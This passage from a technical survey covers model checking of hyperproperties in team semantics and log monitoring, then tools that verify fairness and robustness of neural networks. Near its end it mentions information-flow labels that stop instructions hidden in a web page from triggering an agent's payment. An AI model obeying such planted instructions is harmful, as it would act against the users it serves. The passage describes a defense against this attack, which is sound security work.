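The rules don't cover F or a splitjunction between two formulas that aren't flat. This is unavoidable, because F p isn't k-coherent for any k. Non-inference isn't k-coherent for any k either.

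### Left-flat formulas

Bounded termination concerns infinitely many runs, but they have to share only one deadline. Virtema and colleagues define the left-flat fragment of TeamLTL with ⊘ and Å, in which the runs share only finitely many such decisions. A formula is left-flat if ψ is flat in every subformula of the form ψ U φ or ψ W φ.

Since G φ abbreviates φ W ⊥, the formula after G is on the left side of W and has to be flat, which excludes G dep(i; o). F φ abbreviates ⊤ U φ, and ⊤ is flat, so any formula in the fragment may follow F. The fragment includes F dep(i; o), which requires a step at which the current prompt bit determines the reply bit. It also includes F G ¬a, because ¬a is flat. The fragment allows the robustness atom, since ⊘ and Å can express it, but excludes inclusion atoms and ∼.

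Virtema and colleagues translate left-flat formulas into HyperQPTL. This logic extends HyperLTL with quantifiers over new propositions that have the same values on all traces. Such a proposition can be on at some steps and off at others, so choosing one amounts to choosing a set of steps. F p becomes:

∃m ∀π. F m ∧ G(m → X G ¬m) ∧ G(m → p_π)

The first two conditions say that m is on at exactly one step, and the third says that p is true on every run at that step. For F dep(i; o), we also have to guess a lookup table, which records the reply for each prompt. Let the proposition a give the reply when the prompt bit is off, and b the reply when it is on. The last condition then becomes:

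G(m → ((¬i_π → (o_π ↔ a)) ∧ (i_π → (o_π ↔ b))))

This method can also handle splitjunctions such as F dep(a; b) ∨ F dep(c; d), an example from Virtema and colleagues that HyperLTL can't express. The translation guesses a step and a lookup table for each side. Every run must then fit one of the two sides, which we can check for each run separately. The algorithm never has to find the two subteams, because the guessed steps and tables determine which runs can go in each.

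If formulas that aren't flat were allowed on the left of U, they might require a new shared decision at every step. We can evaluate a flat formula on each run separately.

The translated formula is longer by only a constant factor and has one quantifier alternation, from ∃ to ∀. Model checking is therefore in EXPSPACE, or in PSPACE if the formula is fixed and only the system grows. If the formula is also k-coherent, HyperLTL is the better choice for large systems because model checking with HyperLTL is then in NL.

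These bounds apply to formulas written with ⊘ and Å, so translating a dependence atom can add to the cost. We can avoid the doubly exponential list of cases by writing one condition for each combination of inputs v:

¬(x = v) ∨ (y ⊘ ¬y)

All runs with inputs v must then have the same output. Five input bits need only 32 such conditions, but the number grows exponentially with the number of bits, and checking may require exponential time in any case. Krebs and colleagues prove that model checking for TeamLTL with dependence atoms is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a nondeterministic algorithm can solve in exponential time. The formulas in their proof use F as their only temporal operator, so they meet the left-flat condition.

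Å ψ is always flat, so we can guarantee that a formula is left-flat by putting Å in front of every left side.

### Separate clocks and sets of traces

In asynchronous TeamLTL, F φ lets us choose a different step for each trace. Kontinen and colleagues study a set-based version, in which we choose one or more steps for each trace and put all the resulting shortened traces in the new team. One run can then appear in a team at several stages at once.

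Their example is the formula G(p ⊘ q) on a run where only p is true at step 0 and only q is true from step 1 onwards. If teams are multisets, one copy of the run satisfies the formula, because p or q is true at every step. Two copies violate it, because one can be at step 0 while the other is at step 1. If teams are sets, even a single run violates it, because the run can be at both steps at once.

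This strictness makes checking easier. To evaluate G, we consider one team that contains every run at every step, so the choice between the two sides of ⊘ can't change over time. G(p ⊘ q) is therefore equivalent to G p ⊘ G q. In general, we can choose one side of each ⊘ in advance, so a formula with n occurrences of ⊘ is equivalent to 2^n LTL formulas joined by ⊘, none of them longer than the original. An algorithm can check these formulas one at a time and reuse the same memory. Model checking for this logic is PSPACE-complete.

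However, many formulas no longer express the intended requirement. G(o ⊘ ¬o) now means that the reply bit never changes in any run. G dep(i; o) now requires the same lookup table from i to o at every step. An assistant that repeats Bob's bit at even steps and inverts it at odd steps violates this requirement, although it satisfies the synchronous version.

Model checking is still decidable with ∼, provided ∼ doesn't occur after G or on the left of U. Kontinen and colleagues show that each such formula is equivalent to a list of cases joined by ⊘. Each case requires all runs to satisfy one LTL formula, and each of several other LTL formulas to be true of at least one run.

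Inclusion atoms at a single step fit this form, so the set-based fairness condition (q, a, y) ⊆ (q, ¬a, y) is checkable. Non-inference puts G in front of an inclusion atom, which the restriction forbids. Kontinen and colleagues use the formula G(∼¬p₁ ⊘ ∼¬p₂) to show why G is a problem. The formula requires that at every step, p₁ or p₂ is true in some run of the team. A single run that alternates between p₁ and p₂ satisfies it, but satisfies neither G ∼¬p₁ nor G ∼¬p₂, so we can't choose one side of the disjunction in advance.

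Rewriting a formula with ∼ as a list of cases can make it exponentially longer, and nested negations can repeat this growth. The upper bound on the running time is a tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height is polynomial in the length of the formula. A tower of five 2s is a number with 19,729 digits. The known lower bound is PSPACE-hardness, so the actual running time could be far smaller than the upper bound.

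*A Remark on the Expressivity of Asynchronous TeamLTL and HyperLTL* shows that the logic with this restricted ∼ can express exactly what we can build with "and", "or" and "not" from HyperLTL formulas that have one quantifier each. This logic therefore can't express non-interference. Suppose a formula built from n such formulas did express it. Without their quantifiers, the n formulas have some combination of truth values on each run, and whether a system satisfies the whole formula depends only on which combinations occur. Take 2^n + 1 runs in which Bob's prompt bit is always off and the replies all differ. At least two of them have the same combination. A system with only one of these two runs satisfies non-interference and a system with both violates it, but the formula can't distinguish them.

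### The open problem for synchronous TeamLTL

Model checking for plain synchronous TeamLTL with splitjunctions is PSPACE-hard, and its decidability is still open. In 2023, Kontinen and colleagues listed the problem as PSPACE-complete in a table of known results, but the 2025 journal version adds a footnote limiting that entry to formulas without splitjunctions. Krebs and colleagues also leave the general problem open in an October 2025 revision of their overview, and no solution appears to have been published since.

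Virtema and colleagues prove that HyperQPTL⁺ can express every formula of TeamLTL with ⊘ and Å. The translation needs only one quantifier that can give a new proposition different values on different traces, and uses it to record how splitjunctions divide the team. But model checking for HyperQPTL⁺ is undecidable in general, so the translation doesn't settle whether model checking for this extension of TeamLTL is decidable. A translation into HyperQPTL would settle it, and Virtema and colleagues ask whether one exists.

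The formula for an assistant with two hidden modes shows how a requirement can fall outside all the synchronous fragments and still be checkable:

G dep(i₁, i₂; o) ∨ G dep(i₂, i₃; o)

The formula contains a splitjunction, isn't k-coherent for any k, and isn't left-flat, because dependence atoms appear under G. The set-based asynchronous version can handle it, but would require each mode to use the same lookup table at every step.

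HyperQPTL can express the synchronous meaning directly. A lookup table with two input bits has four entries, and one quantified proposition can hold the value of one entry at every step. Eight propositions therefore describe both modes, even if the tables change over time:

∃a₀₀ ∃a₀₁ ∃a₁₀ ∃a₁₁ ∃b₀₀ ∃b₀₁ ∃b₁₀ ∃b₁₁ ∀π. G(o_π ↔ a[i₁, i₂]) ∨ G(o_π ↔ b[i₂, i₃])

Here a[i₁, i₂] abbreviates the entry for the two input bits of π at the current step, and b[i₂, i₃] works the same way. If every run fits one of the tables at all steps, we can divide the runs by which table they fit. Conversely, any suitable division gives us the tables. Model checking for HyperQPTL is decidable, so we can check this formula on any finite system.

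HyperQPTL can also express G(i → F o), the formula from the earlier sections that requires runs with a prompt at the same step to share a reply step. The HyperQPTL version requires that for every step k there is a step m, no earlier than k, such that every run with a prompt at k has a reply at m.

The method has difficulty with G(i → F o) ∨ G(i → F o). To satisfy this formula, we must divide the runs into two groups that each satisfy G(i → F o), and we must choose the groups once, before considering individual steps. For each group, we then need a function that maps every prompt step k to a reply step m. A quantified proposition gives only a set of steps, so there is no obvious way to write this formula in HyperQPTL.

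### Restricting the system

Another option is to allow every formula but restrict the systems. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde (2026) do this in *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* for second-order HyperLTL, which extends HyperLTL with quantification over sets of traces. Model checking for this logic is undecidable in general, but decidable if the system's only loops are in final states that repeat forever.

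The complexity of model checking depends on whether paths can rejoin after they separate. In a tree-shaped system, each state has at most one predecessor, so there are at most as many runs as states. One bit per run is enough to describe any set of runs, and model checking is in PSPACE if the formula is fixed. In other acyclic systems, paths can rejoin. A chain of 20 two-way forks that each rejoin can have 61 states and more than a million runs. Model checking for these acyclic systems is in EXPSPACE.

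Finkbeiner and colleagues find that checking is much easier for formulas in which each set is the smallest one that meets a given condition. Checking a fixed formula of this kind takes polynomial time on tree-shaped systems and exponential time on acyclic ones. The prototype by Beutner and colleagues handles these formulas.

The one-step lending model is tree-shaped. A chat assistant with a maximum conversation length is acyclic if its states record how many steps have passed. Both have finitely many runs, so every TeamLTL formula is checkable on them too. But the result for the assistant doesn't cover conversations longer than the maximum, where a leak might first appear.

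### Which requirements each fragment covers

The table applies the restrictions on formulas to the main requirements. "Changed" means that the formula is in the asynchronous fragment but has a different meaning there. Checking each requirement with its original meaning is decidable, except for the one in the last row, which none of these methods settles.

| Requirement | Formula | No splitjunction | k-coherent | Left-flat | Asynchronous, on sets |
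|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness, one step | dep(q; y) | Yes | k = 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Global robustness, one step | close(x₁, x₂; y) | Yes | k = 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Set-based fairness condition | (q, a, y) ⊆ (q, ¬a, y) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Demographic parity on a numbered list | One case for each number of approvals, joined by ⊘ | No | k depends on the list | Yes | Yes |
| Reply depends only on the current prompt | G dep(i; o) | Yes | k = 2 | No | Changed |
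| Observational determinism | (i ∧ G(o ⊘ ¬o)) ∨ (¬i ∧ G(o ⊘ ¬o)) | If the model stores the first prompt | k = 2 | No | Changed |
| Non-interference | A(G(i ⊘ ¬i) → G(o ⊘ ¬o)) | No | k = 2 | No | Changed |
| Robustness to d changed prompts | A(H_d → G(o ⊘ ¬o)) | No | k = 2 | No | Changed |
| Non-inference | G((i, o, s) ⊆ (i, o, ¬s)) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bounded termination | F p | Yes | No | Yes | Changed |
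| Shared reply step | G(i → F o) | No | No | No | Changed |
| Two hidden modes | G dep(i₁, i₂; o) ∨ G dep(i₂, i₃; o) | No | No | No | Changed |
| Shared reply step within each of two groups | G(i → F o) ∨ G(i → F o) | No | No | No | Changed |

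## Checking a finite log of recorded runs

The methods so far need a transition system that describes every possible run. For a deployed assistant, often only a log of past conversations is available. A log is a finite set of runs, so an algorithm can check any formula on it by trying every split, even if the formula uses unrestricted ∼. But the result applies to the log and not necessarily to the system that produced it.

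Krebs and colleagues call this problem path checking. The task is to decide whether a finite team of eventually repeating traces satisfies a given formula.

### Extending a record to an infinite trace

Each trace in a path-checking problem has a finite beginning t₀ and a finite loop t₁ that repeats forever. A recorded conversation has only a beginning, so somebody has to choose the loop, and that choice can change the answer. Suppose the log contains two conversations that stop as soon as the reply bit comes on:

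t = {i}, {o}

u = {i}, ∅, {o}

So far we have extended each recorded run by repeating its last state. This keeps the reply bit on in both traces from step 2 onwards, so the team satisfies F o. If we add empty states instead, the reply bit is never on in both traces at the same step, so F o is false.

Empty states cause a different problem for non-inference. Once every conversation is over, Alice's private bit is off in all of them. The atom (i, o, s) ⊆ (i, o, ¬s) then fails, because it requires a matching run in which the bit is on. G requires the atom to hold at every step, so the formula with G in front fails on every non-empty log.

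A third option is to shorten the runs. In the finite-trace version of HyperLTL that Finkbeiner describes, evaluation stops at the end of the shortest run that the formula names. TeamLTL doesn't name runs, so the cut would have to apply to the whole log, and one single-message conversation would reduce all the others to their first step. Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) face the same difficulty in *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties*, where the logic quantifies over sets of traces. They require all traces to have the same length, and suggest padding them to match the longest or cropping them to match the shortest.

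### The recursive algorithm

The algorithm of Krebs and colleagues applies the truth clauses of TeamLTL directly, calling itself on subformulas. For φ ∨ ψ, it goes through every subset of the team, checking φ on the subset and ψ on the remaining traces. For φ U ψ, it tries each step k in turn.

The search for k only has to cover the longest beginning and one period of the whole team after it. That period is the least common multiple of the loop lengths, so loops of 4 and 6 steps repeat together every 12 steps. If every trace just repeats its last state, the period is 1, and nothing new can happen after the end of the longest record.

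For splitjunctions, we only need to try parts that don't overlap, because plain TeamLTL is downward closed. If two overlapping parts satisfy φ and ψ, we can remove the shared traces from one of them, and the smaller part will still satisfy its formula.

Suppose the reply bit is on only at step 1 in one conversation, only at step 2 in another and only at step 3 in a third, and all three records end with an empty state. To check F o ∨ F o, the algorithm tries all eight ways to split the conversations into two parts. In every split, at least one part contains two or more conversations. These have no reply step in common, so the formula is false.

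The algorithm can take exponential time but needs only polynomial memory. The recursion depth is at most the length of the formula, and each level stores one team and the current position in the list of splits or steps. Krebs and colleagues also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so it is PSPACE-complete. Checking an ordinary LTL formula on one repeating trace takes polynomial time.

The hardness proof translates quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for every x there is a y such that x and y differ", into path-checking problems. Each variable has two traces, one for "true" and one for "false", on which a marker q comes on at different steps. The formula F q ∨ ψ expresses "there is a y". The part of the team that satisfies F q can contain only one of the two traces, and the trace left over for ψ gives the value of y. For "for every x", a U operator makes the check run at two different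 steps, and a helper trace forces out a different value each time. The proof uses only plain TeamLTL, so splitting and shared time are enough to make the problem hard.

The problem stays PSPACE-complete after adding ∼, ⊘ and any finite set of first-order definable atoms, such as dependence and inclusion atoms. For ∼ and ⊘, the algorithm reverses or combines the answers for smaller formulas. For an atom, it evaluates the defining first-order formula on the list of traces. It must also let the parts of a splitjunction overlap, because formulas with ∼ need not be downward closed. Checking formulas of the same language on a transition system, by contrast, is as hard as third-order arithmetic.

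### Where the cost lies

With n runs, there are 2ⁿ ways to split the log into a left and a right part that don't overlap. If the parts can overlap, each run can go left, right or into both, which makes 3ⁿ splits. The last two columns assume a million splits checked per second.

| Runs | Splits without overlap (2ⁿ) | Covers with overlap (3ⁿ) | Time for 2ⁿ | Time for 3ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 million | About 3.5 billion | 1 second | 58 minutes |
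| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | About 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 13 days | 385,000 years |

Checking an atom takes little computation by comparison. To check dep(i; o), we go through the log once and store the first reply bit seen for each prompt bit. The atom is false if a later run has the same prompt bit and a different reply bit. To check (i, o, s) ⊆ (i, o, ¬s), we collect the combinations of i, o and s that occur in one pass, then use a second pass to check that each has a match with the same i and o and the opposite s. A log of a million runs needs a few million operations per step.

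We can also check non-interference in a single pass if we group the conversations by their complete sequence of prompts and check that the replies agree within each group. The general algorithm would try 3ⁿ covers, because non-interference contains a splitjunction when written out in full.

Some splits that look expensive are also manageable. Take the formula for an assistant with two hidden modes:

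G dep(i₁, i₂; o) ∨ G dep(i₂, i₃; o)

Each atom compares only pairs of runs, so we can list which pairs can't be together on the left and which can't be together on the right. If we then put one run on the left, every run that conflicts with it there has to go on the right, which may force others to the left, and so on. If this leads to a contradiction, we try the first run on the right instead. For 1,000 runs, there are 499,500 pairs to compare, but about 10^301 possible splits.

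This shortcut fails with three modes. Consider the formula G dep(i; o) ∨ G dep(i; o) ∨ G dep(i; o) and a log built from a map, with one run for each country and one step for each border. At each border's step, the runs for the two countries that share it have the prompt bit on and different reply bits, and all other runs have every bit off. Two runs can be in the same part exactly when their countries share no border, so the formula is true exactly when the map can be coloured with three colours, which is NP-complete to decide.

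The same jump occurs in first-order dependence logic, where a team is a table. According to *Tractability Frontier of Data Complexity in Team Semantics* (2015), checking a splitjunction of two dependence atoms is always in NL, but some splitjunctions of three are NP-complete. Barlag (2026) states in *Aspects of Coherence in Dependence Logic* that a quantifier-free formula of this logic is k-coherent for some k exactly when first-order logic can express it. A standard database query could therefore check any such formula.

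### From the log to the system

A very small log can prove a leak. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) describes a leak that Bonakdarpour noticed in EDAS, a conference submission system. Its web page listed four of an author's papers, one accepted, one rejected and two still pending. In the "Session" column, the accepted paper and one pending paper showed "not yet assigned", while the rejected paper and the other pending paper had a blank. The author could therefore work out both pending decisions.

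Because non-interference is downward closed, a violation in the recorded runs means that the whole system violates it. Passing the check does not rule out violations involving unrecorded runs, although a random sample can support the statistical guarantees described earlier.

Inclusion atoms behave differently, as the next table shows for a growing log of one-step conversations. Each row gives the verdict on all runs logged so far, with each run's last state repeated forever.

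| New run | Non-interference | G((i, o, s) ⊆ (i, o, ¬s)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. {i, s, o} | True | False, because {i, o} is missing |
| 2. {i, o} | True | True |
| 3. {s} | True | False, because ∅ is missing |
| 4. ∅ | True | True |
| 5. {i} | False | False, because {i, s} is missing |
| 6. {i, s} | False | True |

Run 5 violates non-interference, and no later run can undo this, because it has the same prompt as runs 1 and 2 but a different reply. The atom's truth value changes with every run. It may be false because the log is incomplete, and if it is true, the next run may make it false by lacking a match. In this one-step example, the atom would become permanently true if all eight combinations of i, s and o appeared, but {o} and {s, o} are still missing and the assistant may never produce them. We would also expect these six runs from a harmless assistant that tosses a coin when Bob's bit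 is on and otherwise sends nothing, so a violation of non-interference proves a leak only if randomness can't explain it.

For a failing log to refute the system, its traces must also be real runs. If a record breaks off mid-conversation, the repeats of its last state are made up. Bounded termination, F p, fails on such a log even if the conversation ended properly later. Unfinished records can't refute the version of non-interference that compares whole conversations, but two of them can refute the stricter, 2-safety version.

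### Monitoring with named traces

Monitoring means checking a log while it is still growing. Finkbeiner distinguishes a parallel model, in which a fixed number of runs advance together, from a sequential one, in which runs arrive one after another with no limit on their number. Conversations with an assistant fit the sequential model better.

For a HyperLTL formula with two universal quantifiers and a safety condition, the basic sequential algorithm builds a finite automaton that reads two runs side by side and detects violations. It stores one automaton state for each pair of runs. It also stores every run seen so far, because a later run may conflict with an earlier one, whereas an LTL monitor can usually discard a run after checking it. A log of 1,000 runs has a million ordered pairs, including each run paired with itself. The monitoring tool RVHyper checks fewer pairs when it recognises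 that, for a given formula, the order of the runs doesn't matter or a run can't conflict with itself.

Formulas that mix ∀ and ∃ have the same problem as inclusion atoms. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) tests monitors for generalised non-interference on 200 recorded runs from each of 30 small programs. A monitor that used only the log wrongly reported violations for at least seven of the programs, because the matching runs existed but weren't in the log. A second monitor avoided these errors by searching the program itself for each missing run.

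They also tested a requirement with only universal quantifiers, where the difficulty was finding two runs that conflict. A simulated robot moved to a secret target on a 10 × 10 grid, passing through a public sequence of areas, and the monitor had to detect whether the robot's route revealed the target. With the log alone, detection could take hundreds of runs, and the monitor often stopped after 2,048 without finding a violation. It never found one when the public sequence was longer than nine areas. A monitor that could rerun the robot with the same public input usually needed only one or two recorded runs.

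### Monitoring with sets of traces

Beutner and colleagues' 2024 monitor handles second-order HyperLTL. In the parallel model, quantifiers over sets of traces add no expressive power, because b trace names can stand for any set of at most b runs. In the sequential model, their tool, MoSo, determines from a formula's structure whether a verdict can be final. It reports a violation as final if adding runs can never repair it, which is equivalent to the formula being downward closed, and a success as final if adding runs can never undo it. Success is final for the TeamLTL formula ∼¬y, "the lender approved at least one applicant", because the formula stays true once the log contains one approval.

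How hard a log is to check depends partly on how the monitor stores it. Runs with the same beginning can share states, which gives a tree with one branch per run. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner prove that checking a fixed HyperLTL formula on such a tree needs only logarithmic memory, however often ∀ and ∃ alternate. If runs also share endings, the tree becomes an acyclic graph that can be much smaller, but formulas with alternating quantifiers become harder to check. With one alternation, the problem is NP-complete or coNP-complete, depending on which quantifier comes first.

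The January 2026 results of Finkbeiner and colleagues extend this comparison to second-order HyperLTL. Checking a tree is PSPACE-complete when the formula is part of the input, as it is for TeamLTL with ∼ on a log. If the formula is fixed and requires only that suitable sets exist, the problem is NP-complete, like the map-colouring example. Each switch in the formula between "there is a set" and "for every set" moves the problem one level up the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP and lies within PSPACE.

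Formulas are again much easier to check when each set is defined as the smallest one that meets a given condition. Beutner and colleagues measured the difference on the muddy children puzzle, in which children reason about what the others know. With four children, MoSo took 0.2 seconds when the formula defined its sets this way, but hadn't finished after a minute when it had to search through arbitrary sets.

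## How these requirements are checked on learned systems today

A log records only what a system has done, and few developers have a transition system that describes everything it could do. To get guarantees about a trained network, researchers mostly analyse the network itself. Ten 8-bit inputs allow 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, combinations of values, and checking a requirement that compares two runs means covering about 10⁴⁸ pairs. Verifiers therefore analyse whole sets of inputs at once.

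### Abstraction

An abstraction replaces the exact behaviour of a network with a simpler description that includes all of it. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, illustrate this with a tiny network. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

output = z₁ + z₂

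The function max(0, ·), called ReLU, makes such networks non-linear. In z₁ the sum is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. In z₂ the difference can range from −1 to 1, so the verifier replaces ReLU with a band that contains it, bounded by two straight lines. It then computes an output range of 0 to 3, while the true range is 0 to 2.

This bound proves that the output never exceeds 3.5. If the limit is 2.5, the network still meets it, but the verifier raises a false alarm. It can then split the problem into the cases x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂. The network is linear in each case, and the bound drops to 2. Splitting repeatedly like this is called "branch and bound".

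Such an abstraction can add runs that the network doesn't have, but it never removes any. A verifier can therefore use it to prove requirements that still hold when runs are removed, such as robustness, individual fairness and non-interference. This doesn't work for non-inference, because the only match for a real run could be one that exists only in the abstraction, and the verifier would then approve a system that leaks information.

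### A bounded model of a language model's output

For language models, one can instead drop unlikely runs. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds a Markov chain of the next few tokens after a fixed opening. At each step, the paper's tool, LLMChecker, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or until it has k of them, and assigns the remaining probability to a dead-end state. A standard probabilistic model checker then calculates how likely the text is to have some feature, such as leaning towards male or female words.

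They tried this on older models with at most 7 billion parameters. One test used the opening "The player won because", with α = 0.8, k = 15 and five more generated tokens. For Mistral-7B, the chain had about 255,000 states and took 6.4 hours to build and another 7 to check. The text leaned male with probability 3.65% and female with probability 0.30%. For Gemma-7B, the same settings gave only 94 states and no useful output. Another test used the opening words of the novel *Lolita*. The next five tokens closely matched the original with probability 33% for Gemma-7B and 6% for Gemma-2B.

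These figures are lower bounds, because the tool doesn't explore the dead-end states. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep only 33%. The loss can be small in practice. In a two-token test on Gemma-2B, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637, but the probability of male-leaning text only from 0.4% to 0.5%. Still, a result of zero doesn't prove that the full model never produces the feature. For 2-safety requirements, dropping runs has the opposite effect to abstraction. As with a log, a violation is real, but a pass doesn't cover the missing runs.

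Each LLMChecker query concerns one opening. To measure sensitivity to wording, Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with near-synonyms and compared the separate results. "Athlete" and "champ" led to male-leaning text much more often than "contestant" and "jock" did. This tests robustness, but the comparison is made outside the logic.

The chain is also a tree, since every state has its own history, so every TeamLTL formula is decidable on it if we ignore the probabilities. But the Mistral chain has more than 200,000 complete runs, so no algorithm could try every way of splitting them.

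### Two copies of one network

Self-composition reduces a requirement on pairs of runs to a requirement on single runs of a larger system. The non-interference check on two copies of the four-state assistant was an example. CertiFair, the tool by Khedr and Shoukry, applied the idea to neural networks in 2022. It combines two copies of a classifier h into a product network that takes a pair of inputs, x and x′. Each weight matrix W becomes a larger matrix with W in two diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere, so neither copy affects the other. A last layer computes:

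|h(x) − h(x′)|

ReLU neurons can compute absolute values exactly, because |a| = max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0). The classifier is individually fair if and only if the product network outputs 0 for every pair of similar people. This is an ordinary property of one run of the product network, so an existing verifier can check it, although the problem is NP-hard in general.

Khedr and Shoukry used small networks, with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons each. They divided the input space by its categorical features, such as race and gender, and reported the percentage of combinations in which the verifier found no unfair pair. On Adult, a dataset for predicting incomes, they compared this global check with a local one that covered only inputs near the people in the data. When similar people could differ by 0.02 in each numerical feature, scaled from 0 to 1, the local check certified 89% and the global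 check 7%. With a tolerance of 0.1, the figures were nearly 100% and 66%. A classifier can therefore pass the local check for everyone in its dataset and still treat many other possible applicants unfairly.

Adding a penalty for unfairness during training raised certified fairness on the Adult dataset from 6% to 100% and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.3%. On data about law students, certified fairness rose from 7% to 52%, but accuracy fell from 87.6% to 79.9%, and the share of positive decisions fell from 21.5% to 9.1%. Part of that gain may come from refusing more people, since a classifier that refuses everyone is perfectly fair by this measure.

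Boetius and Leue turned self-composition into a general format by placing the copies between two small auxiliary networks. The first generates the inputs to compare. For global robustness, it takes an input x and a perturbation τ, with each coordinate of τ between −δ and δ, and outputs x and x + τ, clipped to the permitted range. The second reads the outputs y and y′ and computes a number that is non-negative exactly when they are acceptable:

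ε − max_j |y_j − y′_j|

Designers set the weights of these auxiliary networks by hand instead of training them, so the networks express the requirement exactly. Boetius and Leue write monotonicity and Lipschitz conditions in the same format, and any verifier that accepts general computational graphs can check them.

### Tracking the difference between two runs

Analysing the two copies separately ignores how close their inputs are. In the tiny network, if the two inputs differ by at most 0.01 in each coordinate, a verifier that only bounds each output between 0 and 3 can only bound their difference by 3. A verifier that tracks the difference itself can bound the changes in x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ by 0.02 each. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the output changes by at most 0.04, though the true maximum is 0.02.

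TwoSafe, the tool by Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, tracks differences in this way. It also uses a weaker version of the 2024 confidence-based definition of global robustness. The 2024 definition applies whenever the network is confident about either of the two inputs, while the weaker version applies only when it is confident about both. The weaker version suits systems that send uncertain cases to a person.

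The table gives TwoSafe's times for proving the weaker version, with a tolerance of 0.001 on rescaled inputs and a limit of two hours.

| What the network predicts | Inputs | ReLU neurons | Confidence threshold 0.6 | Confidence threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 2 seconds | Not reported |
| Particle types at CERN | 16 | 80 | No answer | 5 seconds |
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 5 | 300 | 1 hour 55 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
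| Physical activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 11 seconds | 6 seconds |

The 2024 verifier had only handled networks with up to 15 ReLU neurons. On the three larger networks, it ran out of time or memory or reported false counterexamples. A higher threshold makes checking faster because the property then covers fewer pairs of inputs. A larger network can be easier to check than a smaller one. The aircraft network at the lower threshold needed nearly 169,000 splits, while the larger activity network needed none. The activity network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe found a real violation in that network within 11 seconds.

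Such a proof guarantees nothing if the network never reaches the required confidence. Athavale and colleagues found inputs that reach it for every network except the aircraft one, so the proof for that network may guarantee nothing. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* reports clear cases of this problem in networks built from logic gates, which a solver can represent exactly. On the Adult data, when numerical features could differ by four or five bits, no valid input reached the confidence at which the proof applied.

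Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, tested networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. Their tool, SABRE, splits a problem according to whether the difference between two runs at some neuron is positive or negative. They posed 817 robustness problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. An earlier verifier, RaVeN, solved 115 without splitting, and SABRE solved another 204, leaving 498 unsettled. Together they solved 54% of the problems for the smaller of two networks that read handwritten digits, but only 21% for CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. On CIFAR, splitting on the state of a single neuron in one run solved up to 31 additional problems, compared with 23 for SABRE's method.

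For images, "global" here means that both inputs had to lie in a small box around one chosen image. Even the largest box covered less than a tenth of each pixel's brightness range. These proofs cover many more pairs of inputs than local robustness does, but almost none of the possible images.

### Testing for violations

A testing tool looks for violating runs without having to cover every case. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) describes PyFair, which searches for two people who differ only in protected attributes but get different decisions. PyFair runs two copies of the network on actual inputs and records the path, which is the direction taken at each branch in the computation. It then uses a solver to find a pair of inputs that would follow a different path. If PyFair covers all the paths without finding an unfair pair, and the encoding is exact,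 it has proved that none exists. It rarely covers them all, because two copies of a network with 40 ReLU neurons can have up to 2⁸⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons.

Verification can find an unfair pair or prove that none exists, but it doesn't repair the model. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) gives this as a reason to certify fairness during training instead, which is also the aim of CertiFair's penalty.

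Nomos, a language by Christakis and colleagues, can express k-safety requirements in general. A specification has a condition on the inputs, Python code that runs the model, and a condition on the outputs. From this, the framework generates a test program that takes an input, transforms it, runs the model on both versions and compares the results. For example, the program can add the complaints from one hotel review to another and check, without a correct label for either review, that the model's output doesn't become more positive.

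| Data | Model | Requirements violated | Distinct violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Neural network | 7 of 12 | 960 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Decision tree | 6 of 12 | 295 |
| German credit applications | Neural network | 6 of 10 | 295 |
| German credit applications | Decision tree | 6 of 10 | 287 |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 1 of 1 | 22 |
| Spoken commands | Neural network | 1 of 1 | 14 |
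| Hotel reviews | Neural network | 4 of 4 | 3,288 |
| Simulated Moon landing | Learned policy | 2 of 2 | 3,459 |

The models violated 33 of the 52 requirements. The numbers in the last column depend on how many tests the framework ran, so they aren't a ranking of the models. This kind of testing only needs to run the model, so it also works for systems far too large to verify.

### Labels around a language model

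Language models have billions of parameters, far more than these verifiers can handle. For agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and calendars, researchers instead enforce non-interference in the surrounding program. They use information-flow control, which labels every piece of data and restricts where it may go based on its label. *SPA* (2026) applies this method to agents that keep data from one query to the next. It describes confidentiality labels, which record who may see the data, and integrity labels, which record how far the data can be trusted. Integrity labels keep instructions hidden in a web page from triggering a payment.

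*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced the FIDES system, describes a basic planner that keeps one label for the whole conversation. Each new message or tool result adds its label to the conversation's label, and everything the model writes gets the combined label. An assistant that has read only Bob's prompt may reply to him. If it then opens Alice's calendar, the conversation's label becomes "Alice only", and the program blocks any further message to Bob.

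This works without knowledge of the model's internals. If the program allows a message to Bob, the model has received none of Alice's data. Changing her data would therefore leave the model's input unchanged, and with the same random seed the model would produce the same message.

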